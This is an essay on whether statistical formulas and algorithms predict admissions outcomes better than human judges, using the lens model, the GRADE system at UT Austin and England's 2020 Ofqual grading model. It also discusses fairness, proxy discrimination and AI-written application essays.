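We can use these numbers to estimate how often each method would correctly predict which of two randomly chosen students will get better grades. If predictions and grades both follow a bell curve, the formula would be right about 70% of the time and human judgement about 66%. For job performance, the figures are about 65% and 59%. The formula's advantage is well worth having over thousands of applicants, but either method will often be wrong about which of two particular people will do better.

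In Dawes's results, the formula had a correlation of .4 and the committee .2, a difference one dean dismissed by saying, "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that explaining 16% of the variation is better than explaining 4%, and asked why anyone assumed the other 84% was predictable. Some of it depends on things that haven't happened yet, such as whom a student falls in love with. College grades are also only moderately predictable. *Role of Mental Abilities and Conscientiousness in Explaining College Grades* cites a large study in which high-school grades and SAT scores each had a validity of about .37.

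The row for other academic outcomes needs more caution. It covers professors' evaluations, comprehensive exam performance and degree completion, and it includes the only sample in which people clearly predicted better than the formula. In that sample, a 1964 study of 38 graduate students by Robertson and Hall, faculty ratings had a validity of .74 and the formula had .54, but the faculty had a measure of achievement that the formula lacked. Without this study, the row's average for human judgement would fall from .46 to about .38. But that would leave only 123 students with human predictions, which is not much evidence for a gap between people and formulas either.

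Kuncel and colleagues call the number of studies modest and accept that unpublished ones may be missing. Their results don't imply that human judgement is worthless. *A meta-analysis of the relationship between individual assessments and job performance* (2015) pooled 39 studies in which assessors formed an overall view of each candidate, and found the assessors' recommendations useful.

### Why a formula can beat the person it copies

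It seems odd that a model of a judge should outperform the judge. Kuncel and colleagues explain it with the lens model, which grew out of work by the psychologist Egon Brunswik. An officer cannot see Ben's future grades. She has to infer them from cues, such as his school grades, test scores and letters. Researchers use the same cues to fit two weighted sums, one that predicts the outcome and one that predicts what the officer will say. The officer's validity, r, is then

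r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

- Re is the correlation between the outcome and the weighted sum that best predicts it. It measures how predictable the outcome is from these cues.
- Rs is the correlation between the officer's predictions and the weighted sum that best describes them. It measures how consistently she uses her own weights.
- G is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is high if her weights are close to the right ones.
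- C is the correlation between the parts of the outcome and of her predictions that the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive if she tends to depart from her usual weights in the right cases, perhaps because she has noticed something that is not among the cues.

Suppose an officer's weights are nearly right (G = .9) and she is fairly consistent (Rs = .8). The outcome is moderately predictable (Re = .6), and she has a little extra insight (C = .05). Then

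r = (.9 × .6 × .8) + (.05 × .8 × .6) = .432 + .024 ≈ .46

If the college replaces her with a formula that uses her own weights every time, Rs becomes 1 and the second term disappears, so the validity is .9 × .6 = .54. The best formula also has the right weights, so G becomes 1 and the validity is .60. More than half of the officer's shortfall therefore comes from inconsistency. Even if her principles are good, she might give an essay more weight late in the afternoon than she would have that morning.

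Departing from her usual weights helps if she does it in the right cases. To predict as well as the best formula, she would need a C of about .35, seven times her current value.

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) reports averages for these quantities across 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers. C averaged .05. The judges' validity averaged .55, and the validity of the models of the judges averaged .64. C was higher for experts, at .17, which suggests that experts know some things the models leave out. Even a C of .17 would raise our officer's validity only to .51, still below that of the model of her.

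These averages come mostly from laboratory experiments, often with only two or three cues, so they are a rough guide to admissions decisions. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* also criticises earlier summaries for failing to correct properly for measurement error. C also depends on which cues the researchers included. If a teacher's letter is not among them, whatever an admissions officer learns from it counts as extra insight. Karelaia and Hogarth found a C of .13 in tasks where judges had to find or assess the cues themselves, compared with .03 where researchers supplied them.

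### Interviews and second readers

A college also needs its selectors to agree with one another, because each applicant meets only some of them. *A meta-analytic perspective on the valid use of subjective human judgement* (2018) reviewed the evidence for medical schools and also drew on hiring research. In 33 studies of traditional interviews, the average reliability was about .42, which is the correlation we could expect between applicants' scores if they were interviewed twice, with different interviewers and different questions.

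Unreliable scores cannot predict much, because in theory a score's validity cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, which here is about .65. Interviews were far below that in a review of more than 100 studies. Their validity for outcomes such as grades, clinical skill and job performance was about .29, even after corrections that raise the figure. The review did not cover more structured formats in which applicants have a series of short interviews.

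Averaging several interviews helps. If one has a reliability of r, the average of k independent interviews has a reliability of

k·r ÷ (1 + (k − 1)·r)

If one interview has a reliability of .42, averaging two raises it to .59 and averaging four raises it to .74. But averaging does not remove a prejudice that all the interviewers share, and it works less well if they influence one another. In Harvard's Department of Government, the second professor to read a PhD application could see the first one's score and comments. King, Bruce and Gilligan (1993), in *The Science of Political Science Graduate Admissions*, thought it almost impossible not to be swayed by them, especially after reading two or three hundred files. They wrote a program that hid the earlier scores. They also found that some professors gave higher scores than others on the old 14-point scale, so they introduced a new scale with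 a description for every ten points.

Their study is also the best evidence here in favour of a committee. King and colleagues had read Dawes and hoped to improve the department's choices with statistics, but found that the committee's scores predicted students' grades well. Once they took those scores into account, GRE results, undergraduate grades and the other numbers did not improve the prediction. The professors had apparently used all the information in the numbers and learnt something more from the letters and personal statements.

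King and colleagues withheld the figures to protect applicants' privacy, so we cannot tell how strong the result is. The department admitted only 40 to 50 people a year, so few that a useful formula might easily show no benefit. Still, the lens model gives a reason to believe the result. All or nearly all of the committee's roughly six professors read the hundred or so strongest files, and the study used the average of their scores. Averages like these are far more consistent than one person's judgement, such as that of an officer who reads 875 files alone.

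The research mostly concerns how to combine information, and people may still be the best at gathering it. Dawes describes a study in which doctors examined tissue from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, then an incurable cancer. They rated several features of each sample and its overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long patients lived, but a formula that combined the doctors' ratings of the separate features did, which shows that the doctors had noticed the relevant features but combined them badly.

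A college could likewise have people rate Ben's essay, letters and interview separately, and use a formula to add up the ratings. But the college should be selective about what it includes. Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) warn in *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* that weak information, such as impressions from an unstructured interview, can dilute good information and make a judgement worse. This may have happened to Sarbin's counsellors.

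### The professor with the broken leg

The best-known objection to formulas comes from Meehl's own book. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. Nobody sensible would still rely on the formula, and no formula could include every accident that might keep a professor at home.

People are right to overrule the formula for a broken leg because the fact is certain and its effect is almost certain. Ben's case is less clear. His parent really was ill, but an admissions officer can only guess how far this lowered his grades and how he will do at college. If she overrules the formula for every hardship, she will soon be back to unaided judgement, with its low consistency.

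Dawes tested whether his colleagues would find exceptions. The department had decided to screen out applicants whose grades and test scores were too low. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, report that in the earlier data such a screen would have removed 55% of the applicants the committee rejected and none of those it accepted. In the next admissions round, Dawes told the committee that it would see only applicants who had passed the screen. He secretly included some who had failed it but seemed to have a special strength. Nobody noticed, and none of these applicants was rated highly enough to have any chance of a place. For each one, somebody above the cutoff had a comparable strength.

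This shows that the screen agreed with the committee, not that the rejected applicants would have done badly. But it answers a common argument for making exceptions. An officer who admits Ben for his perseverance has to reject someone with better grades, who may have persevered just as much without her knowing.

Dawes and colleagues also cite a few experiments in which people could see a formula's answer and adjust it, and their adjustments made the predictions worse. When people have a good reason to depart from a formula, it may be better to add that reason to the formula. In one study, a specialist who had examined intensive-care patients predicted their outcomes better than a scoring system called APACHE-II. A later version, APACHE-III, predicted survival more accurately than doctors did.

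This remedy works only for exceptions that come up often enough to measure. Eva finished school in a refugee camp and has no transcript, so her case is much more like that of the professor with the broken leg than Ben's is. A formula based on grades has no input in her case, and it would be foolish to use it just because it does well on average.

### Outcomes nobody sees

Colleges don't know how the applicants they rejected would have done, which is a problem for formulas as well as for officers. If a college has turned down nearly everyone with a record like Ben's, its data on such students will come from the few it accepted, who probably had something else in their favour. A formula fitted to those few might be too optimistic about the rest.

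Missing outcomes can also distort the comparison between people and formulas. Suppose that, among all applicants, a committee's ratings and a formula each have a validity of .48, and that they correlate with each other at .5. The college admits the 10% of applicants the committee rates highest. Those students' ratings are all high and close together, so they no longer predict well which of the students will do best. If the numbers follow a bell curve, the committee's validity among the admitted students will be only about .22. The formula's scores are still fairly spread out, so its validity falls less, to about .35, and it looks much better than the committee even though the two are equally good at predicting success among all applicants.

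Dawes's comparison at Oregon has this weakness, because the committee had chosen the students whose later ratings he used. The gap he found, .38 against .19, is not much larger than the one in this example. In cases like this one, correcting for the narrow range of people studied would shrink the formula's lead, although Kuncel and colleagues think such a correction could only widen it.

But the objection does not explain the whole pattern. Neither Sarbin's counsellors nor the student judges in the Illinois study had chosen the students whose grades they predicted, yet the formula still did better in the Illinois study and for the men in Sarbin's. If colleges had selected those students partly on grades and test scores, the narrower range of grades and scores would have put the formula at a disadvantage. The drawback is that these studies tested people who were not doing their usual job.

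The clean solution would be to admit some applicants at random. King and colleagues suggest a limited version, in which a college would choose at random among borderline applicants. The college would then see how some applicants it normally rejects perform, though it would learn little about those far below the cutoff.

### Old studies and newer models

The samples that Kuncel and colleagues combined date from 1943 to 2003. A formula may go out of date while people adapt, but Dawes and colleagues argue that an organisation can update a formula from its results, whereas people who judge case by case seldom get the systematic feedback that expert intuition requires. Kuncel and colleagues add that a formula remains useful unless something that used to count in a person's favour starts to count against them, and they wrote in 2013 that nobody had ever observed this.

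Chatbots might change what an essay shows about an applicant. A polished essay used to be some evidence of ability, but it could become evidence that the applicant didn't write it. A college that waits for graduation figures will take at least four years to detect the change, while an alert admissions officer may suspect it in the first week. She could then ask the college to drop the essay score from its formula, which would be a better use of her insight than adjusting for the change herself in each file.

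Algorithms have also changed. Most of the formulas in these studies add things up, while a machine-learning model can also let one fact alter the importance of another, as Dancy thinks good judgement must. Some older formulas could do this too, but Grove and Meehl found that it increased the formulas' lead over people by only about two percentage points, leaving aside one unusually large study. This suggests that simple addition captured most of what was useful in those data, though it does not refute Dancy, who was writing about reasons rather than predictions.

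Modern models may gain more by using cues that older formulas could not, such as the text of an essay. In the lens model, this would raise Re. But the gain may be small, as it was for the essay scores in the study by Lira and colleagues.

Not all of these results are evidence for language models. A language model that reads Ben's file and returns an overall rating is not applying a fixed formula of the kind Meehl and Dawes meant. It may weigh the same fact differently in two files, as an officer does, so its Rs may be below 1 even though it runs on a computer. A college would have to test the model's predictions as it would test those of a new reader. A more cautious design would use the model only to extract or rate particular facts, then combine the results with a formula that anyone can inspect. This would follow Dawes's division of labour, except that a machine would also do some of the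 gathering.

### Success at what?

The outcomes in these studies are often narrow. Dawes admits that they are "short-term and unprofound", because researchers can rarely wait for better ones. He would have liked to predict whether graduate students went on to fulfil themselves in their profession, but that would have taken at least twenty years. He doubts that using longer-term outcomes would have helped the judges. The distant future is harder for both people and formulas to predict, so people would do better than formulas only if the formulas' accuracy fell faster than their own, and he sees no reason to expect that.

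One possible reason is that school grades and test scores resemble the college grades they predict, so a formula based on them could lose more accuracy when the outcome is something else. The academic results that Kuncel and colleagues report are consistent with this, since formulas' advantage is .10 for grades and only .01 for other academic outcomes. But the .01 figure comes from three samples, and the advantage is largest for job performance, which is a broad outcome. The evidence does not show that people are better at predicting broad success, or that formulas would keep their full advantage.

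Researchers can learn only which method better predicts the outcome they choose. Suppose a formula correctly predicts that Ana will get higher grades than Ben. An admissions officer might predict the same and still offer Ben the place, because she thinks he will gain more from it or because the college wants to reward what he achieved with fewer opportunities. Researchers who scored her choices against later grades would count this one as an error, even though her prediction was correct.

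## Can the aims of a selection be stated well enough for a machine to pursue them?

If an officer expects Ana to get better grades but gives Ben the place, she has an aim that grades do not measure. She can act on that aim without spelling it out. Developers have to be more definite, because they must choose a target before they train a model.

The choice of what to predict can matter more than anything that happens afterwards. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) imagine a police department that wants to hire good officers. Some of its current officers make many arrests, and others get on well with the community. A model trained to predict arrests will favour applicants who are likely to make them, and the department will gradually fill with such people even if nobody decided that it should.

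### What should the model predict?

First-year grades are the most convenient target, because they are available within a year and nearly every student has them. Ana would almost certainly rank first. But Ben would spend that year making up for the advanced courses his school never offered, so first-year grades may exaggerate the long-run gap between the two. Grades also depend on what students study. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) describes a partial remedy, in which a university trains a separate model for each subject to predict students' standing when they graduate.

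Using graduation as the target avoids rewarding small differences in marks, but most students at a very selective college graduate. Suppose a model gives Ana a 96% chance of graduating and Ben 94%. Ana is ahead again, but the model probably can't estimate such a small difference reliably. This target also treats a student who barely passes as equal to the best student in the year.

Later contribution to society is closer to what many colleges hope for, but it is much harder to record. Income is the easiest substitute, but it would rank a consultant above a nurse in a town short of nurses. Timing is also a problem because, as *Designing Fair Ranking Schemes* (2017) points out, a college can't tune an algorithm for today's applicants with data about students it admitted thirty years ago.

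The committee's past decisions are available immediately, and they reflect everything the committee cared about, including things it never put into words. A model trained on them would probably choose Ana if the committee had judged whole files, and might choose Ben if the committee had judged applicants in context. But if the data don't mention family illness, the admission of someone like Ben will look like an unexplained exception. The model will also copy the committee's mistakes along with its good decisions.

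None of these targets measures how much difference a place would make to the applicant. Suppose Ana has a 96% chance of finishing a degree at this college and a 95% chance at the college she would otherwise attend, while Ben has a 94% chance here and an 80% chance elsewhere. A model that predicts graduation would rank Ana first, but a college that wants to do the most good with the place should choose Ben, because it would raise his chance by 14 percentage points and hers by only one. The developers could only estimate these gains, because nobody can observe the same student at both colleges.

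A college can describe its standard to a language model in words without choosing a target, but it will still need a target to check whether the model is choosing well.

### GRADE at the University of Texas

The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used its own past decisions as the target for GRADE, a system that helped it select PhD students from 2013 to 2019. Applications had almost tripled since the early 1990s, from about 200 a year, and at least two reviewers read every file. Waters and Miikkulainen (2013), who created the system, write in *GRADE* that continuing to review files this way would have taken about 700 hours of professors' time a year.

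Waters and Miikkulainen trained the model on 1,467 applications from 2009 to 2012, each marked as admitted or rejected. A program turned each application into 427 numbers covering grades, test scores, research area, previous universities and the words in recommendation letters. The fitting procedure penalised complicated models, so the final model used only 58 of these numbers. High undergraduate grades and quantitative test scores helped an applicant, as did letters with words like "best", "award" and "research". Words like "good", "class" and "programming" counted against the applicant. Waters and Miikkulainen left out personal statements because including them did not improve the predictions. The model also had no information about publications or prizes.

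GRADE gave each applicant a score from 0 to 5, on the same scale as the human reviewers, and listed the strongest and weakest parts of the file. Of the 588 applicants in 2013, the 27 who scored above 4.4 were likely admissions, the 413 at or below 3.83 were likely rejections, and the 148 in between were uncertain. Professors had to review only the uncertain group in full. They quickly checked the other files for information the model lacked, and wrote a full review only if they disagreed with the score. Borderline files got a second round of reviews, and the committee then met to make the final decisions.

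The department needed 0.62 full reviews per applicant, down from 2.06 in 2011. Waters and Miikkulainen estimate that reviewing took 145 hours, when the old process would have taken 549. GRADE predicted 87.1% of the decisions correctly, only slightly better than the 84.4% that a program would have gotten right by rejecting everybody. It did better with weak applicants, and with almost no mistakes could identify about half of those the committee rejected.

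Even these figures may overstate how well GRADE predicted the professors' decisions, because the professors saw its scores before deciding and may sometimes have followed them. Reviewers did not see the scores in a trial the year before, but the only result Waters and Miikkulainen report from it is a 24% saving in reviews. They did not test whether the department ended up with better students.

### How GRADE inherited the past

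One of GRADE's most important inputs was how applicants from the same university had fared before. The system started from a general assumption about the chance of admission and adjusted it as applicants from that university came through. Suppose the assumption is 10% and counts for as much as ten past applicants, one of them successful. If the department has rejected all 20 people who ever applied from a small college, its estimated rate is

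(1 + 0) ÷ (10 + 20) ≈ 3%

If it has accepted 8 out of 20 from another college, the rate is (1 + 8) ÷ 30 = 30%. GRADE used a logarithm of the odds instead of the percentage, but the effect is the same: a new applicant from the first college starts well behind an equally good one from the second because of decisions about earlier applicants. Those earlier applicants from the first college may have been weak, or the professors may have been snobbish. The model cannot separate these causes, so it would pass on the effects of any snobbery even after those professors had retired.

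The system also sorted universities into "elite", "good" and "other", based on a survey of the department's professors. Waters and Miikkulainen expected to have more decisions to train on every year. If the department did retrain GRADE, the system would have learned from decisions it had influenced.

Its creators tested for bias by giving the model each applicant's gender, ethnicity and national origin, and the model gave all three zero weight. This shows only that these facts did not improve the predictions once the model had all the others. It does not establish the creators' conclusion that the department decided on academic merit. If the committee had undervalued everyone from women's colleges, those colleges' poor admission records would already reflect this, and adding gender might not change the predictions. Inside Higher Ed reported in 2020 that critics had made this objection about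 women's colleges and historically Black universities. They also pointed out that recommenders describe women and men in different words.

The target also depended on the competition within each field, not only on how good the committee thought an applicant was. Applicants in machine learning and robotics were less likely to get in because so many well-qualified people applied in those fields. A low score could therefore reflect a crowded field, although the scale was supposed to measure quality.

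Few people outside the department had heard of GRADE until late 2020, when Yasmeen Musthafa, a PhD student in plasma physics, criticised it on Twitter the day before its creators were due to give a talk at the University of Maryland. During the talk, the department tweeted that it had phased GRADE out because it was aware that such systems could encode bias. According to The Register's *Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI* (2020), a university spokesperson later said instead that the department had stopped using GRADE in early 2020 because changes in data and software had made it hard to maintain. The spokesperson added that GRADE had never admitted or rejected anyone, since at least one person evaluated each applicant at every stage.

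Both reasons could be true. Miikkulainen told The Register that, as far as they could measure, the process "did not add biases", and GRADE may well have been no more biased than the committee it copied. Manish Raghavan, who studies bias in algorithms, was surprised that nobody seemed to have compared its scores across demographic groups, and we can't know without that comparison. But copying a committee faithfully can still make things worse. Committees get new members and change their minds. Steve Rolston, who chaired Maryland's physics department, complained that GRADE had fixed in place whatever bias the committee had in 2013. GRADE also saved time mostly by letting reviewers read low-scoring files less closely, so an applicant whom the old committee would have misjudged had less chance of a careful second look.

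### Two violinists and a cellist

A college that scores applicants separately and admits the highest scorers may not get the best class. Lee and colleagues describe admissions as building a class that has to meet several competing goals. Suppose a music school has two places, and its applicants are two violinists who score 9 and 8 and a cellist who scores 7. The school wants students who can play duets for different instruments, so it gives a pair with both instruments 3 extra points. The two violinists total 17 points, while the stronger violinist and the cellist total 19.

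| Pair | Value |
|---|---|
| Both violinists | 9 + 8 = 17 |
| First violinist and cellist | 9 + 7 + 3 = 19 |
| Second violinist and cellist | 8 + 7 + 3 = 18 |

The best pair is 9 and 7, so the violinist with 8 loses to someone with a lower score. The school can't fix this by raising the cellist's score to 10, because she is worth the extra points only if the other place goes to a violinist, and is still worth 7 if it goes to another cellist.

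The example of the cellist counts against ranking people one at a time, but an algorithm can consider the whole list before deciding, as a committee can. We have written down the value of each pair, and a computer can compare three pairs as easily as a teacher can. A large college has too many possible classes to compare one by one, but a program could build the class step by step, each time adding the applicant who contributes most to the group so far. That doesn't always find the best class, though in our example it would pick the first violinist and then the cellist. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (2020) does something similar for a college that wants both academic merit and a mix of social groups. Setting aside the law, such a college does best if it ranks applicants within each group and takes the top of each list, in proportions that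 give the balance it wants.

It is harder to say why the extra points should be 3. The cellist gets a place if they are anything above 1, and the second violinist does if they are anything below 1. A committee that picks the cellist has treated variety as worth more than one point, even if no member has thought about the number.

### Is it better to state the aim?

Kleinberg and colleagues see an advantage in having to choose the number. When a college trains a model, investigators can find out which outcome it chose and which data it used, and can test how changing one fact about an applicant changes the score. They can question committee members too, but people lie, and often don't know why they chose as they did. A college can also use a model to estimate trade-offs. If admitting more students from minority groups would lower average first-year grades, because those students went to worse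 schools, the college can estimate by how much and has to decide whether to accept that. Kleinberg and colleagues add that for any of this to happen, the law would have to make organisations keep their data and models and open them to inspection.

A committee's trade-offs can stay hidden, as they did at the University of California, Los Angeles. The university adopted holistic review in 2006, while affirmative action was legally banned, after protests that it enrolled too few students from under-represented minorities. According to *The Academic Consequences of Affirmative Action Bans Combined with Diversity Targets*, these groups' share of admitted students rose by about 3 percentage points, but the larger changes were within each group. In every group, admission rates fell for applicants with high SAT scores and low income and parental education. Probably few of the protesters had wanted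 that. Researchers had to infer this effect from the decisions afterwards, whereas the university could have tested a written formula on the previous year's applicants before using it.

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues are much less hopeful about stated targets. They use "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. One of their examples is admitting the applicants with the highest predicted first-year grades. GRADE falls outside the definition because it copied past judgements.

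They collected 47 possible cases and examined eight closely, including systems for bail, hiring and lending. In all eight they found at least partial evidence of the same seven flaws:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision, as when a college picks Ana for a place that would help Ben more.
- The target differs from what the organisation really cares about.
- The people in the training data differ from the people the system judges.
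- Social outcomes are hard to predict by any method.
- Errors fall unequally on different groups.
- People can't easily challenge the result.
- People change their behaviour to suit the system.

They conclude that we should presume such systems illegitimate until their developers show otherwise.

Most of these flaws affect people too. An officer predicting Ana's performance also has a narrow idea of success and has never seen how rejected applicants would have done. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and biased, but they object that developers promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency and then fail to deliver them. A college that promised only to be somewhat more consistent than its officers would escape part of this criticism, although it would still owe applicants some evidence. None of the eight cases is a university admissions system, and Wang and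 colleagues think a system that hands out opportunities needs less justification than one that imposes burdens such as detention. Where success is too hard to predict, they suggest a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard.

The two papers agree that a badly chosen outcome can do great harm. Wang and colleagues accept that formal systems make discrimination easier to see, but they worry more that the argument about what is fair may stop once a college has settled on a target. Committees keep having that argument while they decide cases, whereas a model applies one answer to everybody. This is a good point about committees that do argue, but an officer who reads files alone has little time to consider what is fair.

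Stating an aim exactly can also make agreement harder. One member of an admissions committee might choose an applicant, Ben, because he has persevered, and another because the college has too few students from small schools. They can agree to admit Ben without agreeing on how many points hardship is worth, a question that may have no answer if the values have no common measure. But then the next applicant with a similar history cannot tell why Ben was admitted.

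### When the aim changes but the data do not

Until the Supreme Court ruled against Harvard in June 2023, American colleges could consider race to some extent in admissions, and so could a model that ranked applicants. In *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit*, Lee, Harvey and colleagues (2024) simulated the ruling's effect on a ranking model at a selective, engineering-focused university. Thorsten Joachims and René Kizilcec worked on both this study and the 2026 experiment with admissions scores.

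The researchers used 59,833 applications from four years. They trained a model on the first three years' decisions to predict who would be admitted, then used it to rank the fourth year's applicants. They looked at the top 20%, whose applications the university would want to read first. They then removed the twelve inputs about race and ethnicity and retrained the model. They trained each version 1,000 times on slightly different samples of the old applications to see how often the same people reached the top 20%.

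| | With race data | Without race data |
|---|---|---|
| Top group from under-represented minorities | 53% | 20% |
| Top group from low-income families | 31% | 26% |
| Top group whom the university had admitted or put on the waiting list | 47% | 49% |
| Average test-score percentile in the top group | 97.0 | 97.8 |
| All applicants who were almost always in the top group | 9% | 5% |
| All applicants whose place in or out of it varied with the sample | 31% | 42% |

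The share of minority applicants fell by more than half, while test scores rose by the equivalent of about ten points on the SAT. More applicants' rankings also depended on which old files happened to be in the sample.

The paper's title goes further than this evidence. The model was used only to set who would be read first, and it was trained on decisions made when race could be considered. Removing race from the inputs did not remove its influence on those decisions, so the second model was reproducing race-conscious decisions with some of the information missing. A college that rethought its aims after the ruling might choose quite differently. Lee, Harvey and colleagues note early reports that many selective colleges enrolled fewer minority students, some far fewer, but others did not.

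The old target may also create a legal problem. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) argues that the ruling probably forbids using race as a variable in an admissions algorithm, but that colleges may still use facts that correlate with race, such as test scores, if these serve a lawful goal such as academic achievement. A model trained on decisions from before 2023 may give weight to an applicant's high school partly because it indicates race. Removing race from the data will not prevent this and may make it more likely. The college would do better to choose a new target.

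Removing race also makes predictions less accurate, as Kleinberg and colleagues explained before the ruling. Suppose teachers write weaker letters for Black pupils than their work deserves. A model that has data on race can learn that these pupils do better at college than others with similar letters, and correct for it. Without those data, it will underestimate how well they will do.

### When applicants know what counts

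Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to raise it. Wang and colleagues give the example of job applicants who fill their CVs with words from the job advertisement because they know software will read them. Chatbots have created a similar problem for admissions essays.

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) used commercial detection software and found that 56% of applicants in the latest admissions round had submitted at least one essay probably written mostly by AI. Essays had improved greatly since ChatGPT appeared, especially those from international applicants. Yet applicants with AI-written essays were less likely to be admitted than similar applicants without them. In an experiment, admissions officers could often identify AI-written texts, and they gave lower ratings to texts they suspected were AI-written.

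*Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays* (2026), a study of 6,000 essays sent to an American medical school, found less AI use and no effect on admission. Software flagged 12.3% of personal statements as probably written with AI's help in 2023–24, compared with 2.7% two years earlier. The two studies do not really conflict, because these figures count single essays from the first full round after ChatGPT's release, and applicants had to certify that AI had not written them. Hardly anyone was using AI to write essays in 2021, so the 2.7% suggests how often the software flags honest applicants. At that rate, a school with 5,000 honest applicants would wrongly suspect about 135 of them. The researchers advise against using detection software on individual applications.

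The officers in the first study had adapted to the new essays, but applicants also adapt to the officers. Anderson, who teaches writing to applicants from poorer families, reports in *AI Literacy and the New Admissions Disadvantage* (2026) that these applicants now want to learn what AI prose sounds like so that they can avoid it. Some colleges encourage applicants to use AI, and others set essay questions about it, while the Common App, shared by many colleges, treats AI-generated content as fraud. Pupils at well-funded schools are more likely to have somebody who can explain all this. According to *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), essays are converging on the stories that institutions like, which makes the essays less useful for telling applicants apart.

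Some adaptation is good. If colleges reward hard courses, more pupils will take them, and most will learn something. A college can therefore prefer measures that applicants can raise only by doing what it wants. Ben's year as a carer fits this rule poorly. Giving points for it will not change how many parents fall ill, but more applicants will report an illness in the family, and the college may have to ask Ben for proof.

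## What is an applicant owed, and can an algorithm give it?

Suppose the college refuses Ben a place and he asks whether it treated him fairly. Evidence that its method predicts grades well would not fully answer him. He might complain that the college judged him by what other people had done, that nobody told him why he was refused, that no human considered his case, or that an equally good method would have let him in. He can make any of these complaints without claiming he deserved the place more than Ana. They concern what a college owes everyone who applies, including the people it is right to turn down.

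### Being judged as an individual

The complaint about other people's records appeals to what Binns (2019) calls individual justice in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*. On this principle, a decision about a person should depend on their own qualities and circumstances, not on generalisations about groups they belong to. The idea is close to Aristotle's equity, and German lawyers call it *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, or "justice in the particular case".

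Giving the model more facts about Ben would put him in a smaller group, but it would still group him, as Binns (2022) points out in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*. A model that uses only his school scores him the same as everyone else who went there. Adding his courses, his grades in each year and his duties at home leaves far fewer people in his group. However many facts the model uses, it gives the same score to everyone who shares them, and that score depends on how earlier people with similar facts turned out. Binns therefore argues that only human judgement can serve individual justice.

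The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer has written about the same ideal, but he thinks human judgement generalises too. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, cites him for the point that even good judgement often relies on sound generalisations. An officer who forgives Ben's bad year is assuming that pupils' grades usually recover after falling during a family illness. Without some such belief, she could not use his parent's illness to predict how he will do at college.

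Schauer seems to be right about predictions. The remaining difference is that an officer can respond to a fact nobody planned for, which most trained models cannot, though language models have narrowed the gap.

Using more facts about an applicant can also leave a college with less evidence. If it compares Ben with past students who had similar grades, it may find 500 of them. If it also requires that they attended a school without advanced courses and spent a year caring for a parent, it may find only two and learn very little from them.

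*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) proposes a more modest claim that Ben could make. Every rule suits some people badly, and nobody can list them in advance, because anyone who could would correct the rule. So an organisation should not presume that its rule suits a particular person. Before it harms someone, it should check that the person is not an exception, and it should check more carefully when the harm is greater. It has to consider how much information about the individual the rule uses, how uncertain the prediction still is, and how much damage the decision could do.

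Ben would not have to prove that the college made a mistake, which he couldn't do anyway, because he can't show how he would have done at a college that never admitted him. Cen and Raghavan also argue that some uncertainty will remain however much the college knows. Ben may do better than earlier students like him, and if the college relies on a prediction based on their records, it holds him responsible for what they did.

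The proposal is harder to apply to selection than to some other decisions. Cen and Raghavan think that a decision-maker who is too uncertain should choose the less harmful option. A judge who is unsure about a defendant can grant bail, but a college with one place has to refuse somebody, so giving Ben the benefit of the doubt means rejecting Ana. The right to be an exception can therefore entitle both of them to careful consideration, but it cannot determine which of them the college should choose.

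### England's 2020 exam grades

In 2020 many school leavers in England could reasonably say that an algorithm had judged them by other people's records. The government had cancelled A levels, the exams that most English universities use to select students, because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to estimate the grade each pupil would have got and to rank the pupils in each subject.

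The teachers' grades were generous. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, they would have raised the share of grades at B or above from 51.1% to 65% in a single year. Nearly all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted how pupils would perform on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others, so pupils with strict teachers would have lost out. Ofqual therefore used a statistical model to standardise grades across schools.

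The model started from each school's recent results in the subject and adjusted them if this year's pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors. Ofqual gives the example of a school with 35 pupils taking a subject, where 74.2% of pupils in the previous three years had got a C or better. The model predicted this year's share as

past share + match rate × (expected share this year − expected share in past years)

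= 74.2 + 0.89 × (68.1 − 62.6) ≈ 79.1%

The expected shares show how pupils with the same earlier results usually did nationally. The match rate reflects how many of the school's pupils had earlier results on record. After doing this for every grade, the model assigned the grades in the teachers' ranking order.

| Grade | A* | A | B | C | D | E | U (ungraded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils' ranks | 1–3 | 4–8 | 9–17 | 18–28 | 29–32 | 33–34 | 35 |

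The pupil in 35th place got a U because the model predicted that 3.1% of the class, or about one pupil, would fail. In a group this large, the teachers' own grades played no part, so it made no difference whether they thought this pupil would pass. A later national adjustment could still move pupils close to a grade boundary.

The model did use some individual judgement, since teachers ranked pupils they knew. But the ranking showed only who was better than whom, and the school's past results largely determined how many good grades its pupils could get. An outstanding chemist at a school where nobody had recently got an A* would have been unlikely to get one, unless her whole year group was stronger than earlier ones. GRADE, the Texas system for PhD admissions, had a similar effect on applicants from universities with poor admission records.

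Pupils received their grades on 13 August. Of 718,276 A-level grades, the model had lowered 39.1% from what the teachers proposed, left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). About two-thirds of pupils had at least one grade lowered.

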